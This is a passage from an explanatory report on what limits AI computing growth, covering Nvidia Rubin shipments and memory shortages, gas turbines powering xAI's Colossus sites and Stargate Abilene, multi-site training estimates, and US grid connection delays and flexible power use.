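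Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, may change more. Nvidia originally showed it with a terabyte of memory. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia has since tested versions with 192 or 256 GB, less than the ordinary Rubin has. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the racks for Rubin Ultra would slip to 2028, though Nvidia says its plans are intact. A Rubin Ultra with 192 GB could still train models quickly, but it could hold fewer long agent sessions in memory at once. A memory shortage would therefore probably limit the use of AI agents more than the training of new models.

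### Rubin shipments and world computing power

Nvidia sold nearly $20 billion of Rubin systems in the quarter that ended in October 2026, almost a fifth of its data center revenue. By December it was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. With 72 chips per rack and eight stacks of memory per chip, that is more than 72,000 chips and 576,000 stacks a month. Even at 16-bit precision, each month's shipments have nearly three times the computing power of the cluster that trained Grok 4. The memory shortage may have limited Rubin shipments, but Nvidia still calls this the fastest product launch in its history.

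Across all designers, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when H100 sales took off. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect the wait for Rubin. The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled in a single quarter of 2026, so the industry doesn't appear to be about to stall.

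The installed base has grown faster than new sales, tripling in 2025 according to Epoch AI, because it was small when the boom began in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the installed base will slow to that rate.

Frontier training has been growing faster than that. Grok 4's cluster had about 1% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2025. If the largest run grows fourfold a year while the world's total grows 2.5 times, its share reaches about 10% by 2030, assuming runs don't get longer. With fivefold growth, which is closer to the trend since 2020, the share reaches nearly a third, more than the 26% that Epoch AI's 2024 forecast allowed for a single run. At its present growth rate, chip supply could therefore support fourfold annual growth in training until 2030, but probably not fivefold, unless developers lengthen their runs.

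### Taiwan and the Strait of Hormuz

A sudden interruption to supply from Taiwan could do more damage than any of these shortages. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic chips and nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but a logic die is useless without memory, packaging and a substrate, and much of that work happens in Taiwan too. Nvidia has 150 suppliers there for Rubin alone.

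If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan's exports, developers would still have their existing chips. But world computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, so a year without new chips would leave them with about 40% of the computing power they had expected. Rebuilding the plants elsewhere would take several years, given how long a single memory plant takes to build in peacetime.

Chipmaking in Taiwan also depends on imported fuel and materials. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, including liquefied natural gas from Qatar, which is also a leading producer of the helium that chip plants need. Qatari gas and helium reach Taiwan through the Strait of Hormuz, so the 2026 crisis there put both at risk. Any disruption was too small to reverse the growth in chip sales. Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to October was 110% higher than a year earlier. A longer closure could have a larger effect,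 because stored gas and helium can keep a plant running for some weeks but not for a year.

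## Colossus and Stargate Abilene: powering a single giant data center

A large training run needs hundreds of megawatts in one place, and American utilities often take years to supply that much. xAI (now part of SpaceX) brought in its own gas generators for its Colossus data centers around Memphis, Tennessee. Stargate Abilene, which the developer Crusoe built in Texas for OpenAI and Oracle, gets most of its electricity from the grid.

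The table compares their *IT power*, the power that reaches the servers, excluding cooling and other overhead. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which combine satellite images with permits and company statements.

| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | April 2024 | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| First large cluster | 139 MW after 4 months | 239 MW after 8 months | 103 MW after 16 months |
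| Later capacity | 340 MW after 15 months | 946 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |

On-site gas explains only part of xAI's lead. xAI moved into existing buildings, including a closed Electrolux factory, while Crusoe started on open scrubland. Abilene also had a 200 MW substation from 2022, enough to power its first two buildings, so construction was probably the main limit on speed there.

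### Colossus: gas first, the grid later

Utilities told xAI that powering its first cluster would take years, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. xAI instead brought in truck-mounted gas engines, which began arriving in June 2024. By September 2, the site had 100,000 H100 chips and about 140 MW of IT power. Construction took 122 days according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, or 131 days by Epoch AI's dates.

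xAI didn't have to wait for a factory to make the equipment, because it rented much of it. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, describe 34 engine units from the company VoltaGrid and 16 MW turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the peak. The local utility later supplied 150 MW, and a second substation appears to have doubled that. xAI then removed most of the turbines, leaving 12 with a combined capacity of about 198 MW, along with batteries that can deliver roughly 120 MW.

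Colossus 2 still had no utility power in May 2026. Its electricity comes from Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line, where xAI bought a former power plant site. Cleanview counted 59 turbines there in mid-May, with about 1.3 GW of capacity. Epoch AI elsewhere multiplies server power by 1.4 to account for cooling and other overhead. On that basis, 946 MW of servers would need about 1.3 GW at peak, which is all of the turbines' capacity. xAI has since added more turbines, and Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) gives the total as 69.

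The turbines cost little compared with what the computing power earns. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month for computing power at the two Colossus sites, so its payments would cover the purchase in under two months.

Not every developer could do the same, though. xAI's projects account for 67% of Solaris's order book, which leaves much less for other renters.

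### The permit dispute and the pollution

Mississippi's environmental regulator let xAI run the turbines for up to 12 months without air permits because they sit on trailers and so counted as "temporary" and "mobile". In March 2026 the regulator approved 41 permanent generators totaling 1.2 GW, but they arrived late, and it gave some of the temporary units five more months.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the turbines in April. On October 30, federal judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan and let the case proceed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She had already refused a Justice Department request to dismiss the case on national security grounds. She has not yet decided whether to order the turbines shut down while the case continues.

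xAI told the court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. In August it said it would replace the unpermitted ones with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. A shutdown order before then could take much of Colossus 2 offline. On-site gas saved xAI years of waiting for the grid but left its largest site dependent on a court ruling.

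Satellites have measured the pollution. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) found that the Southaven turbines raised nitrogen dioxide in the air above the area by about half, the most anomalous increase among 656 US urban locations since 2020. TIME reported that University of Tennessee researchers found average concentrations near Colossus 1 had risen by only 3%, although peak levels had risen by 79%.

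*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) estimates that turbines without catalytic controls emit 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, turbines producing 600 MW around the clock would emit about 5,400 US tons a year. The NAACP's claim that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons is therefore plausible.

Catalytic controls would remove much of this pollution. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* calculates that the benefits of installing controls on new turbines exceed the costs over the turbines' full service life, but not over a temporary stay. The company that leases the turbines to xAI depreciates them over 25 years.

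The shortage of new turbines has also led xAI to use old aircraft engines. The Missouri company ProEnergy converts General Electric engines from retired airliners into generators of up to 50 MW. xAI has installed eight of them in Mississippi, Mathur reports in *US AI data centres turn to retired jet engines*, citing The New York Times. The converted engines are generally less efficient than turbines designed for modern gas plants, and their permits allow twice as much carbon monoxide as those for the site's other turbines. The permanent plant the state approved in March included eight ProEnergy units, so these are probably the first part of it to arrive.

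Crusoe ordered 13 of the same generators in April 2026, according to TechRadar's *Data center providers are turning to old jet engines*. It gave up a $1.25 billion order for 29 new turbines from the aircraft startup Boom Supersonic in September, Soha's *Cái khó ló cái khôn* reports.

### Stargate Abilene: planned and operating capacity

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) surveyed the seven American sites in OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate program. Their planned capacity totaled more than 9 GW, including cooling and other overhead. Only Abilene was operating. Epoch AI estimated that it had reached 0.6 GW and would reach its planned 1.2 GW by the third quarter.

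That was too optimistic. Five days later, Oracle disclosed that only 200 MW of IT power was running. Epoch AI halved its estimate to about 0.3 GW and moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. Two of the buildings it had counted looked finished from above but weren't yet fully operational. Satellite images are good evidence of construction but can't show whether the chips inside are running.

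In September, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the other two were running by November 1, which would complete the original plan. Oracle didn't give a date for them, so Epoch extrapolated from the pace of the earlier buildings.

OpenAI had also considered expanding the site to about 2 GW, but dropped the idea in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* describes failed financing talks and a winter storm that disrupted the liquid cooling for several days. It also cites a report in The Information that the real reason was power. The expansion would have had to wait about a year for electricity, and by then Nvidia's Rubin chips would have made the planned Blackwell chips look dated.

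Microsoft took the neighboring land instead and is adding two more data center buildings and a 900 MW power plant, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). Epoch AI expects the two buildings to hold about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027. In this case, slow power delivery seems to have affected who uses the site more than whether anyone builds there.

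Abilene also has its own gas plant, with ten turbines and about 360 MW of capacity. Oracle has described it as backup for the grid, which draws partly on nearby wind farms. Other Stargate sites will depend more heavily on gas. The plans for Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico, each use gas to supply about 2 GW.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

A developer that wants to generate its own power can choose among several kinds of equipment. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted for use on the ground, while industrial turbines are simpler machines designed for ground use. Reciprocating engines work like car engines but can be more than 40 feet long. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust of a large gas turbine to make steam, which drives a second turbine.

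The table uses figures that Pandey and colleagues gave in December 2025. Costs include installation.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Delivery and installation | Cold start to full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months to deliver, 2–4 weeks to install | 5–10 minutes |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months to deliver | about 20 minutes |
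| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months to deliver, up to 10 months to install | 10 minutes |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install | Probably slow |
| Large combined-cycle plant | Hundreds of MW | Not given | Orders booked into 2028–29, then about 2 years to build | 30 minutes or more |

Combined-cycle plants turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Pandey and colleagues estimate that they are 50–80% more efficient than turbines without the steam stage, which implies an efficiency of roughly 33–40% for the simpler turbines. Fuel cells convert about 49–57% and emit almost no air pollution besides carbon dioxide, which makes permits easier to get. Reciprocating engines are more efficient than turbines at partial load, but a 2 GW site would need hundreds of them, and some would be down for servicing every week.

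Developers often take whatever generating equipment they can get soonest. One plant for Meta in Ohio, for example, combines three models of turbine with 15 reciprocating engines.

A stand-alone power plant can be made reliable with less spare capacity if it uses small generators. The American grid supplies power about 99.93% of the time, which leaves roughly six hours of outages a year. A stand-alone plant needs spare generators to match that. To supply 200 MW, Pandey and colleagues suggest nine 30 MW turbines, so that one can fail while another is out for maintenance. That is 35% more capacity than the site uses. A site running on one very large turbine might need an entire second turbine as backup.

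Spare generators make on-site power expensive, but delaying a data center's opening can cost more. For a 200 MW data center, 280 MW of generators, including spares, would cost $560 million at $2,000 per kilowatt. Pandey and colleagues estimate that opening such a site six months early brings in $1 billion to $1.2 billion in revenue. That revenue also has to cover fuel, chips and other expenses, but a developer with chips ready to install still has a strong reason to buy the generators.

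The developer can also save money by accepting less reliability. A training run can restart from a saved copy of the model after an outage, so a site used only for training can operate with fewer spare generators than one that serves customers around the clock.

### Why AI loads are hard to serve

During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Server loads in AI data centers repeatedly swing by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

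At a site with a gigawatt of servers, that is a jump of 500 MW, as much as 30 of xAI's smaller turbines produce. Even the fastest turbines in the table take minutes to reach full power from a cold start. Turbines that are already running respond sooner, but not within a fraction of a second, so the extra energy first comes from the momentum of their spinning parts. This slows the generators, and the frequency of the current falls below the standard 60 cycles per second. If it falls too far, breakers trip and equipment malfunctions. An isolated plant has fewer generators to absorb the jump than a large grid does.

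Batteries can absorb the shock because they respond almost instantly. Supplying 500 MW for ten seconds takes only about 1.4 megawatt-hours, so the battery has to deliver a lot of power but store little energy. xAI uses Tesla batteries for this. Other operators use heavy flywheels, which can supply power for 5 to 30 seconds, or synchronous condensers, which are spinning machines that steady the voltage and add momentum.

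The need for spare capacity and steady power helps explain why developers have proposed much more on-site generation than they are building. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists on-site gas projects for American data centers totaling 47 GW, and developers had started land clearing or construction on only about a fifth of the projects. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's report, gives 70 GW proposed and 5.6 GW under construction, nearly all of it in the United States. The 70 GW figure probably includes on-site power from sources other than gas.

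By either count, most of the capacity is still only planned. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas may be powering data centers by 2030. It calculates that a reliable on-site plant needs 30–70% more capacity than the data center uses. It also doubts that building on-site gas will always be faster than getting a grid connection while turbines are scarce.

### Record sites since 2024

Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year), and the record for IT power has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold growth a year), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These rates imply that computing power per watt at record sites has risen by about 43% a year, mostly because of newer chips.

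Colossus 1 took the record for data center computing power in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites later held the record, and Colossus 2 was on course to take it in mid-2026 with 1.1 million. Abilene has about 1 million.

Epoch AI's pages differ on which site is largest in late 2026, depending on when each was last updated. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first, with 1,037 MW of IT power, and Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW. Another Epoch AI page lists 1,246 MW for Colossus 2, presumably after a further expansion. Both figures for Colossus 2 exceed the average electricity use of the city of San Diego.

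Known plans suggest somewhat slower growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the largest data center at the start of 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. If the largest site's capacity doubled every seven months from August 2024, it would reach about 5 million by then. Companies can still announce and build a site before 2028, so the gap may close. But even the past rate of 3.3-fold a year is slower than the growth in frontier training compute, which has been fivefold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, the largest training runs would eventually have to last longer or spread over several sites.

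### One training run at 23 sites

Developers have already spread training runs across sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a model trained in many places and xAI's Grok 3 as one trained in a single place. Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion parameters between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

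The simplest method is *data parallelism*. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of data to compute a gradient, which is a proposed change to every parameter. Before the next batch, the sites combine their gradients and make the same update to every copy. They need to exchange about one number per parameter after every batch, but not the training data.

Epoch AI worked out how this could support a 10 GW training run. It chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data center beside each one. (Epoch AI mentions a dozen sites in its summary but uses 23 in its calculations.) A 4,800-kilometer fiber-optic ring would link the data centers. Their 3.7 million chips could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

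The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI wanted the exchange to take at most 5% of that time, or about a quarter of a second.

exchange time ≈ (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ bandwidth + distance × delay per kilometer

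At 16 bits per parameter, a link that carries 6 × 10^15 bits per second, and a delay of 5 microseconds per kilometer, this gives

(72 × 10^12 × 16) ÷ (6 × 10^15) + 4,800 × (5 × 10^-6) ≈ 0.19 + 0.02 ≈ 0.22 seconds

Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, the run would take at most five extra days. Moving the data takes up most of the exchange time, so greater distances would add little time.

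The network would need 30 times the bandwidth of a major transatlantic cable, but it would add less than 0.2% to the cost of the buildings and servers. Laying the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, for a total of $410 million, compared with around $90 billion for the data center buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

The batch size is the most doubtful assumption. Epoch AI extrapolated the 1.1 billion tokens from much smaller experiments, and DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million. A batch that small would take about 0.27 seconds to process, so a 0.22-second exchange for each one would make the run about 80% longer. Faster links, or calculating during the exchange, would recover some of the lost time. Epoch AI also assumed that all the compute would go to ordinary training on existing data. Having the model write its own practice material takes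 much less coordination, so real runs may be easier to divide.

Developers still prefer large sites, for good reasons. Long network links can fail, and the software has to keep 23 sites synchronized. A developer would need permits from many local governments and permission to lay fiber across state lines. A single site can also run any training method that works across several sites, and a future method that needs more communication might work only at a single site.

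Epoch AI expected these advantages to lead developers to use a single site at about a gigawatt, and expected developers to spread out across several sites once they needed more than 10 GW. Developers have been more willing to build large sites than it expected. When Epoch AI wrote its analysis, it knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power, and Colossus 2 had passed that level by May 2026. In August, OpenAI leased a campus with a planned capacity of 10 GW, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. If the campus gets only 3 or 4 GW, OpenAI could still link it to its other sites for a larger training run, but the network would be more complicated and some training time would be lost.

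## The American grid: is electricity holding back data centers?

Most data center developers would still rather connect to the grid than generate their own power, according to the IEA. In parts of the United States, they have to wait years for a connection. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it didn't have enough finished buildings with power. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

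Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues instead that power shortages will add months to construction but not years, because companies that can afford the chips can also pay to get electricity sooner. Both sides accept that power is scarce, but they disagree about whether companies can pay to avoid the wait.

### How much electricity data centers may use

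American data centers now use about 4.5% of the country's electricity, according to *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026) estimates that the share will reach 11.8% in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. That central estimate equals 649 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or 74 GW on average. The researchers start from planned shipments of computing equipment, estimate each device's annual electricity use, and add cooling.

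The IEA expects data centers' electricity use worldwide to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling. It thinks bottlenecks have made much faster growth before 2030 less likely, but that higher demand is possible after that.

These two forecasts are hard to reconcile. For both to be right, the American share of the world's data center electricity use would have to rise from roughly 40% today to 68% in 2030. The difference in method may explain much of the gap. A forecast based on equipment purchases estimates how much electricity the chips would use if all of them had somewhere to run, while the IEA allows for bottlenecks.

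Other forecasts differ in method, scope or time frame. EPRI bases its scenarios on construction projects and varies how many get finished. Anthropic, in a policy report, estimates the electricity needs of AI alone. The research firm BloombergNEF forecasts further ahead, to 2035.

| Forecast for the United States | Covers | Year | Share of electricity | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | All data centers | 2030 | 9.5–15.3% | 74 GW on average (central case) |
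| EPRI | All data centers | 2030 | 9–17% | 56–132 GW of IT capacity |
| BloombergNEF | All data centers | 2035 | 20% | 194 GW |
| Anthropic | AI | 2028 | | At least 50 GW |
| Epoch AI | AI | 2030 | | 30–80 GW |

*Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF's forecast of US data center demand in 2035 was about 78 GW in April 2025 and 106 GW that December, and has risen further since. A forecast that rises 2.5-fold in 15 months is little help to a utility deciding whether to build a plant that will take five years to complete and run for decades.

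Some comparisons make the grid look further behind than it is. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that power to data centers has grown 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown only 2%. But data centers took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth adds about 1% of grid capacity a year, half of what the grid adds. After five more years at those rates, however, data centers would need all of the new capacity, leaving none for electric cars, factories or other users.

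### Why a connection takes so long

Before a utility connects a large new customer or power plant, the grid operator has to check that the existing lines and transformers can handle it. The operator runs a computer model of the grid at peak demand, adds the new project and looks for overloads. It then lists the upgrades needed and estimates their cost, and the developer decides whether to continue. A further study determines how to physically connect the site and what that will cost. If the developer accepts that cost too, it signs an agreement and the utility starts building the upgrades.

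The best data on waiting times cover power plants, which go through a separate but similar queue. Half of the plants that signed connection agreements in 2023 had waited more than 34 months to do so, according to Works in Progress. The median wait for a connection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Both queues delay data centers, which need their own connections and new plants to supply them. In Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, expanding the transmission lines can take eight years or more, according to TechTarget's *Power-constrained data architecture curbing AI ambitions*.

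The queue's rules make it longer. Operators take requests in the order they arrive and charge very little for them, so developers apply early, often, and sometimes for the same project in several places. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests to connect made since 2000. Each withdrawal can invalidate the studies of later projects, because operators assume in those studies that earlier projects will pay for their upgrades. One 242 MW wind farm's bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it had begun operating. When developers can't predict the cost or the wait, they file additional speculative requests. Most operators now study projects in groups, which reduces the damage from any one withdrawal, but the backlog has kept growing.

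The size of a connection queue is a poor guide to real demand, as Texas shows. By April 2026, large customers had requested more than 410 GW of connections from ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid. Data centers made up over 87% of that. The state's record demand is about 86 GW. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) classifies 311 GW of the data center requests as phantom projects. The remaining data center requests, roughly 46 GW, still equal more than half the state's record demand. A state law now requires applicants to show that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study, and accept cuts in supply when the grid is short of power. Speculative requests have slowed since.

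Approved projects also have to wait for transformers. Suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for one kind of bushing, an insulated part that goes inside large transformers, and a missing bushing delays the whole transformer. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have already sold three to four years of output on their main equipment lines. Hitachi announced a new American plant in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

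Large technology companies avoid some of these delays by ordering equipment before they have settled on a building, paying deposits to hold their place, and buying from Chinese manufacturers. Rich buyers can therefore get equipment sooner, partly by making other customers wait longer. This works for a handful of leading AI developers as long as most of the equipment would otherwise have gone to other customers, but not once the developers are mainly outbidding one another.

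### Late data centers and lost computing power

Olivia Wang's *Data center outlook* (2026), written for the research firm Sightline Climate, caused much of the alarm in 2026 by estimating that 30–50% of the data center capacity due that year was unlikely to open on time. The firm had identified at least 16 GW due worldwide, across about 140 projects. In February, only 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although a large data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity was delayed.

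The estimate became less accurate as it spread. TechSpot (2026) wrote that 30–50% of AI data centers planned in the United States would be "delayed or canceled", but Wang's figures were for the whole world, and she predicted delays, not cancellations.

Nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, the most ever, and Wang also said 2026 was on track to beat that, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If half of the 16 GW opened on time, that would be 8 GW, about a third more than in 2025.

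Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work at SemiAnalysis, think even the underlying count is wrong. They say that two companies had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. Over six months, their forecast of what the largest technology companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and their forecast for rented data centers changed by less than 5%. They argue that most of the capacity in the headlines had only been announced, with no financing, no equipment on order and no chance of opening in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so it has a reason to criticize competing ones, but Epoch AI's figures also suggest that Sightline's count is too low. *AI energy use* puts the world's AI data center capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If that had roughly doubled in a year, as the trend suggests, the industry added some 15 GW in 2025,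 more than twice what Sightline counted. Sightline tracks only sites above 50 MW that developers have announced since 2024, so it probably misses a good deal of capacity.

Individual projects frequently run late, often for reasons that have little to do with electricity. The cloud company Nebius promised 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of 2025 but had only about 25 MW working by then. Its builder had planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months but took ten or eleven, because suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling equipment took longer than putting up the building. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50–60% of data center projects to miss their developers' one-to-two-year schedules. That is believable, but the delays would reflect overly optimistic schedules as much as problems with the grid.

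A late data center also reduces the world's computing power by less than its size suggests. Suppose half of Sightline's 16 GW unexpectedly slipped out of 2026. AI capacity would grow from 30 GW to 52 GW over the year, instead of doubling to 60 GW. On the doubling trend, it would have passed 52 GW about two and a half months before the end of the year, so the whole buildout would be that far behind. Even this is probably too pessimistic, because the trend already includes years in which a quarter of the capacity came late.

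If chips meant for a delayed data center go to another building, the delay only changes where the computing takes place. But *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (Construction Owners, 2026) reports that only 1.4% of data center space in major North American markets was vacant in late 2025, although supply had grown 36% in a year. This low vacancy rate is better evidence of a real shortage than the count of late projects, and it fits Nadella's complaint. It doesn't show whether power or chips are scarcer, since a company can lease a hall and then wait for chips to fill it. Memory makers are sold out as well, so power is probably scarcer for some companies while chips are scarcer for others.

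### Electricity is cheap next to idle chips

Epoch AI bases its case on cost, saying that the chips in current frontier data centers cost roughly ten times as much as the power. The calculation below reproduces that ratio for one gigawatt running for one year. It uses Epoch AI's round figure of $30 billion to build a one-gigawatt data center, including chips, spread over four years of useful life. It uses an electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bottom of the range Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4.

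1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours

8.76 billion × $0.08 ≈ $0.7 billion

| Cost of one gigawatt for one year | At 8 cents | At triple the price |
|---|---|---|
| Data center and chips | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Electricity | $0.7 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $9.6 billion |

Tripling the price of electricity raises the total cost by about 17%. Other costs come to about ten times the cost of electricity, or about five times if only the servers are counted, at the $15 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's plan for a 10 GW training run. Even at triple the price, electricity would cost less than the servers.

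Buying generators to avoid a delay is still worthwhile, even though gas plants have become more expensive. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* puts the average cost of building one at more than $3,000 per kilowatt, up from about $1,000 a decade ago. At that price, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $3 billion, which is less than the $3.75 billion of useful life that a data center of the same size loses if it sits idle for six months.

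But turbines may be unavailable even to buyers willing to pay for them, so Epoch AI also added up what suppliers could provide by 2030 and compared the total with an assumed need of 100 GW for American AI.

Epoch AI found that GE Vernova and Siemens plan to make more than 200 GW of gas turbines by 2030 for customers worldwide. American customers bring in 20–40% of the two companies' revenue, which suggests 40 to 80 GW for the United States. Grid planners count on only about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak times, which leaves 32 to 64 GW. New solar panels, at 40 GW a year, come to 200 GW over five years. Epoch AI divides that by five because the sun doesn't always shine, which gives another 40 GW.

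New gas and solar together would add 72 to 104 GW, some of which would go to other customers. Epoch AI expects manufacturers to expand if AI companies pay them to, and it counts batteries and geothermal plants in addition to this total. But under current plans, new gas and solar alone would probably not be enough, so meeting data centers' demand depends heavily on using the existing grid better.

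BloombergNEF's estimate is more pessimistic. The most data center capacity that the American grid has ever connected in one year is 7.1 GW. If it repeated that every year, the country would still be 19 GW short in 2035, even with additional on-site gas, according to Hindustan Times' *AI boom could make data centers consume 20% of US electricity*. That shortfall is about a tenth of BloombergNEF's forecast demand, or roughly one year of growth at the pace it expects in the early 2030s, so the buildout would be about a year late. This is a longer delay than Epoch AI's "months", but it would not halt the buildout. The estimate also assumes that the grid will not connect data centers any faster than its current record over the next ten years.

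Power supply looks tighter over the next two years. Goldman Sachs expects data centers' power use to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW by 2027. That would require adding more than 17 GW a year, about two and a half times the record for annual grid connections. Either much of the new capacity will bypass the grid, or the forecast is too high.

### Switching off for a few hours a year

Utilities build the grid for the few hours when demand peaks, typically in a heatwave. The rest of the time, many plants and lines stand partly idle. In Texas in 2024, 42% of capacity went unused half the time. A data center that agreed to use less power during the peaks could connect without waiting for new plants.

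Researchers at Duke University estimated that the American grid could take on 76 GW of new load this way if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their electricity over the year. The cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours, as Epoch AI explains, so the average cut would be about a quarter of the load. People often misdescribe this as switching off completely for 0.25% of the time, or 22 hours.

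A made-up example shows why so small a cut frees so much. Take a grid that can supply 100 GW, and add data centers that draw a steady 10 GW. They fit easily whenever everyone else uses less than 90 GW. Suppose that everyone else goes over 90 GW for 85 hours a year, by 2.6 GW on average. The data centers then have to give up

85 hours × 2.6 GW = 221 GWh

out of the 87,600 GWh they would otherwise use, which is 0.25%. Bigger additions run into the limit more often. The Duke estimate rises to 126 GW for a cut of 1%, so four times the sacrifice buys only about 1.7 times the capacity.

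Flexible use would cost a data center very little. At an annual investment of $7.5 billion per gigawatt, losing 0.25% of a year's work comes to about $19 million per gigawatt, less than the data center loses in a day of waiting for a connection. But the 76 GW is spare capacity across whole regional grids, and a particular site also needs room on the lines that lead to it. Flexible use won't help much where those lines are full for much of the year.

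Grid operators also have to trust data centers to cut their power use as promised. If tens of gigawatts of data centers failed to cut back on the hottest afternoon of the year, other customers could lose power. PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed letting data centers avoid some charges if they accepted cuts in emergencies, and making cuts compulsory if too few volunteered. Data center companies objected that they would get worse service than existing customers, and utilities said PJM had no authority to do this. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody knows how such a scheme would work at close to 100 gigawatts.

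Batteries may make the promise easier to keep, since a site can run on them for a few hours without slowing its chips. The IEA thinks data centers worldwide could have 20–25 GW of battery storage by 2030, much of it installed anyway to smooth the power swings of AI workloads. Google has agreed to flexible power use in Indiana and Tennessee. But Ostrovsky points out that if this were easy, data centers would already be doing it. It seems reasonable to expect some of the 76 GW by 2030, but not to count on all of it.

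### Opposition and permits

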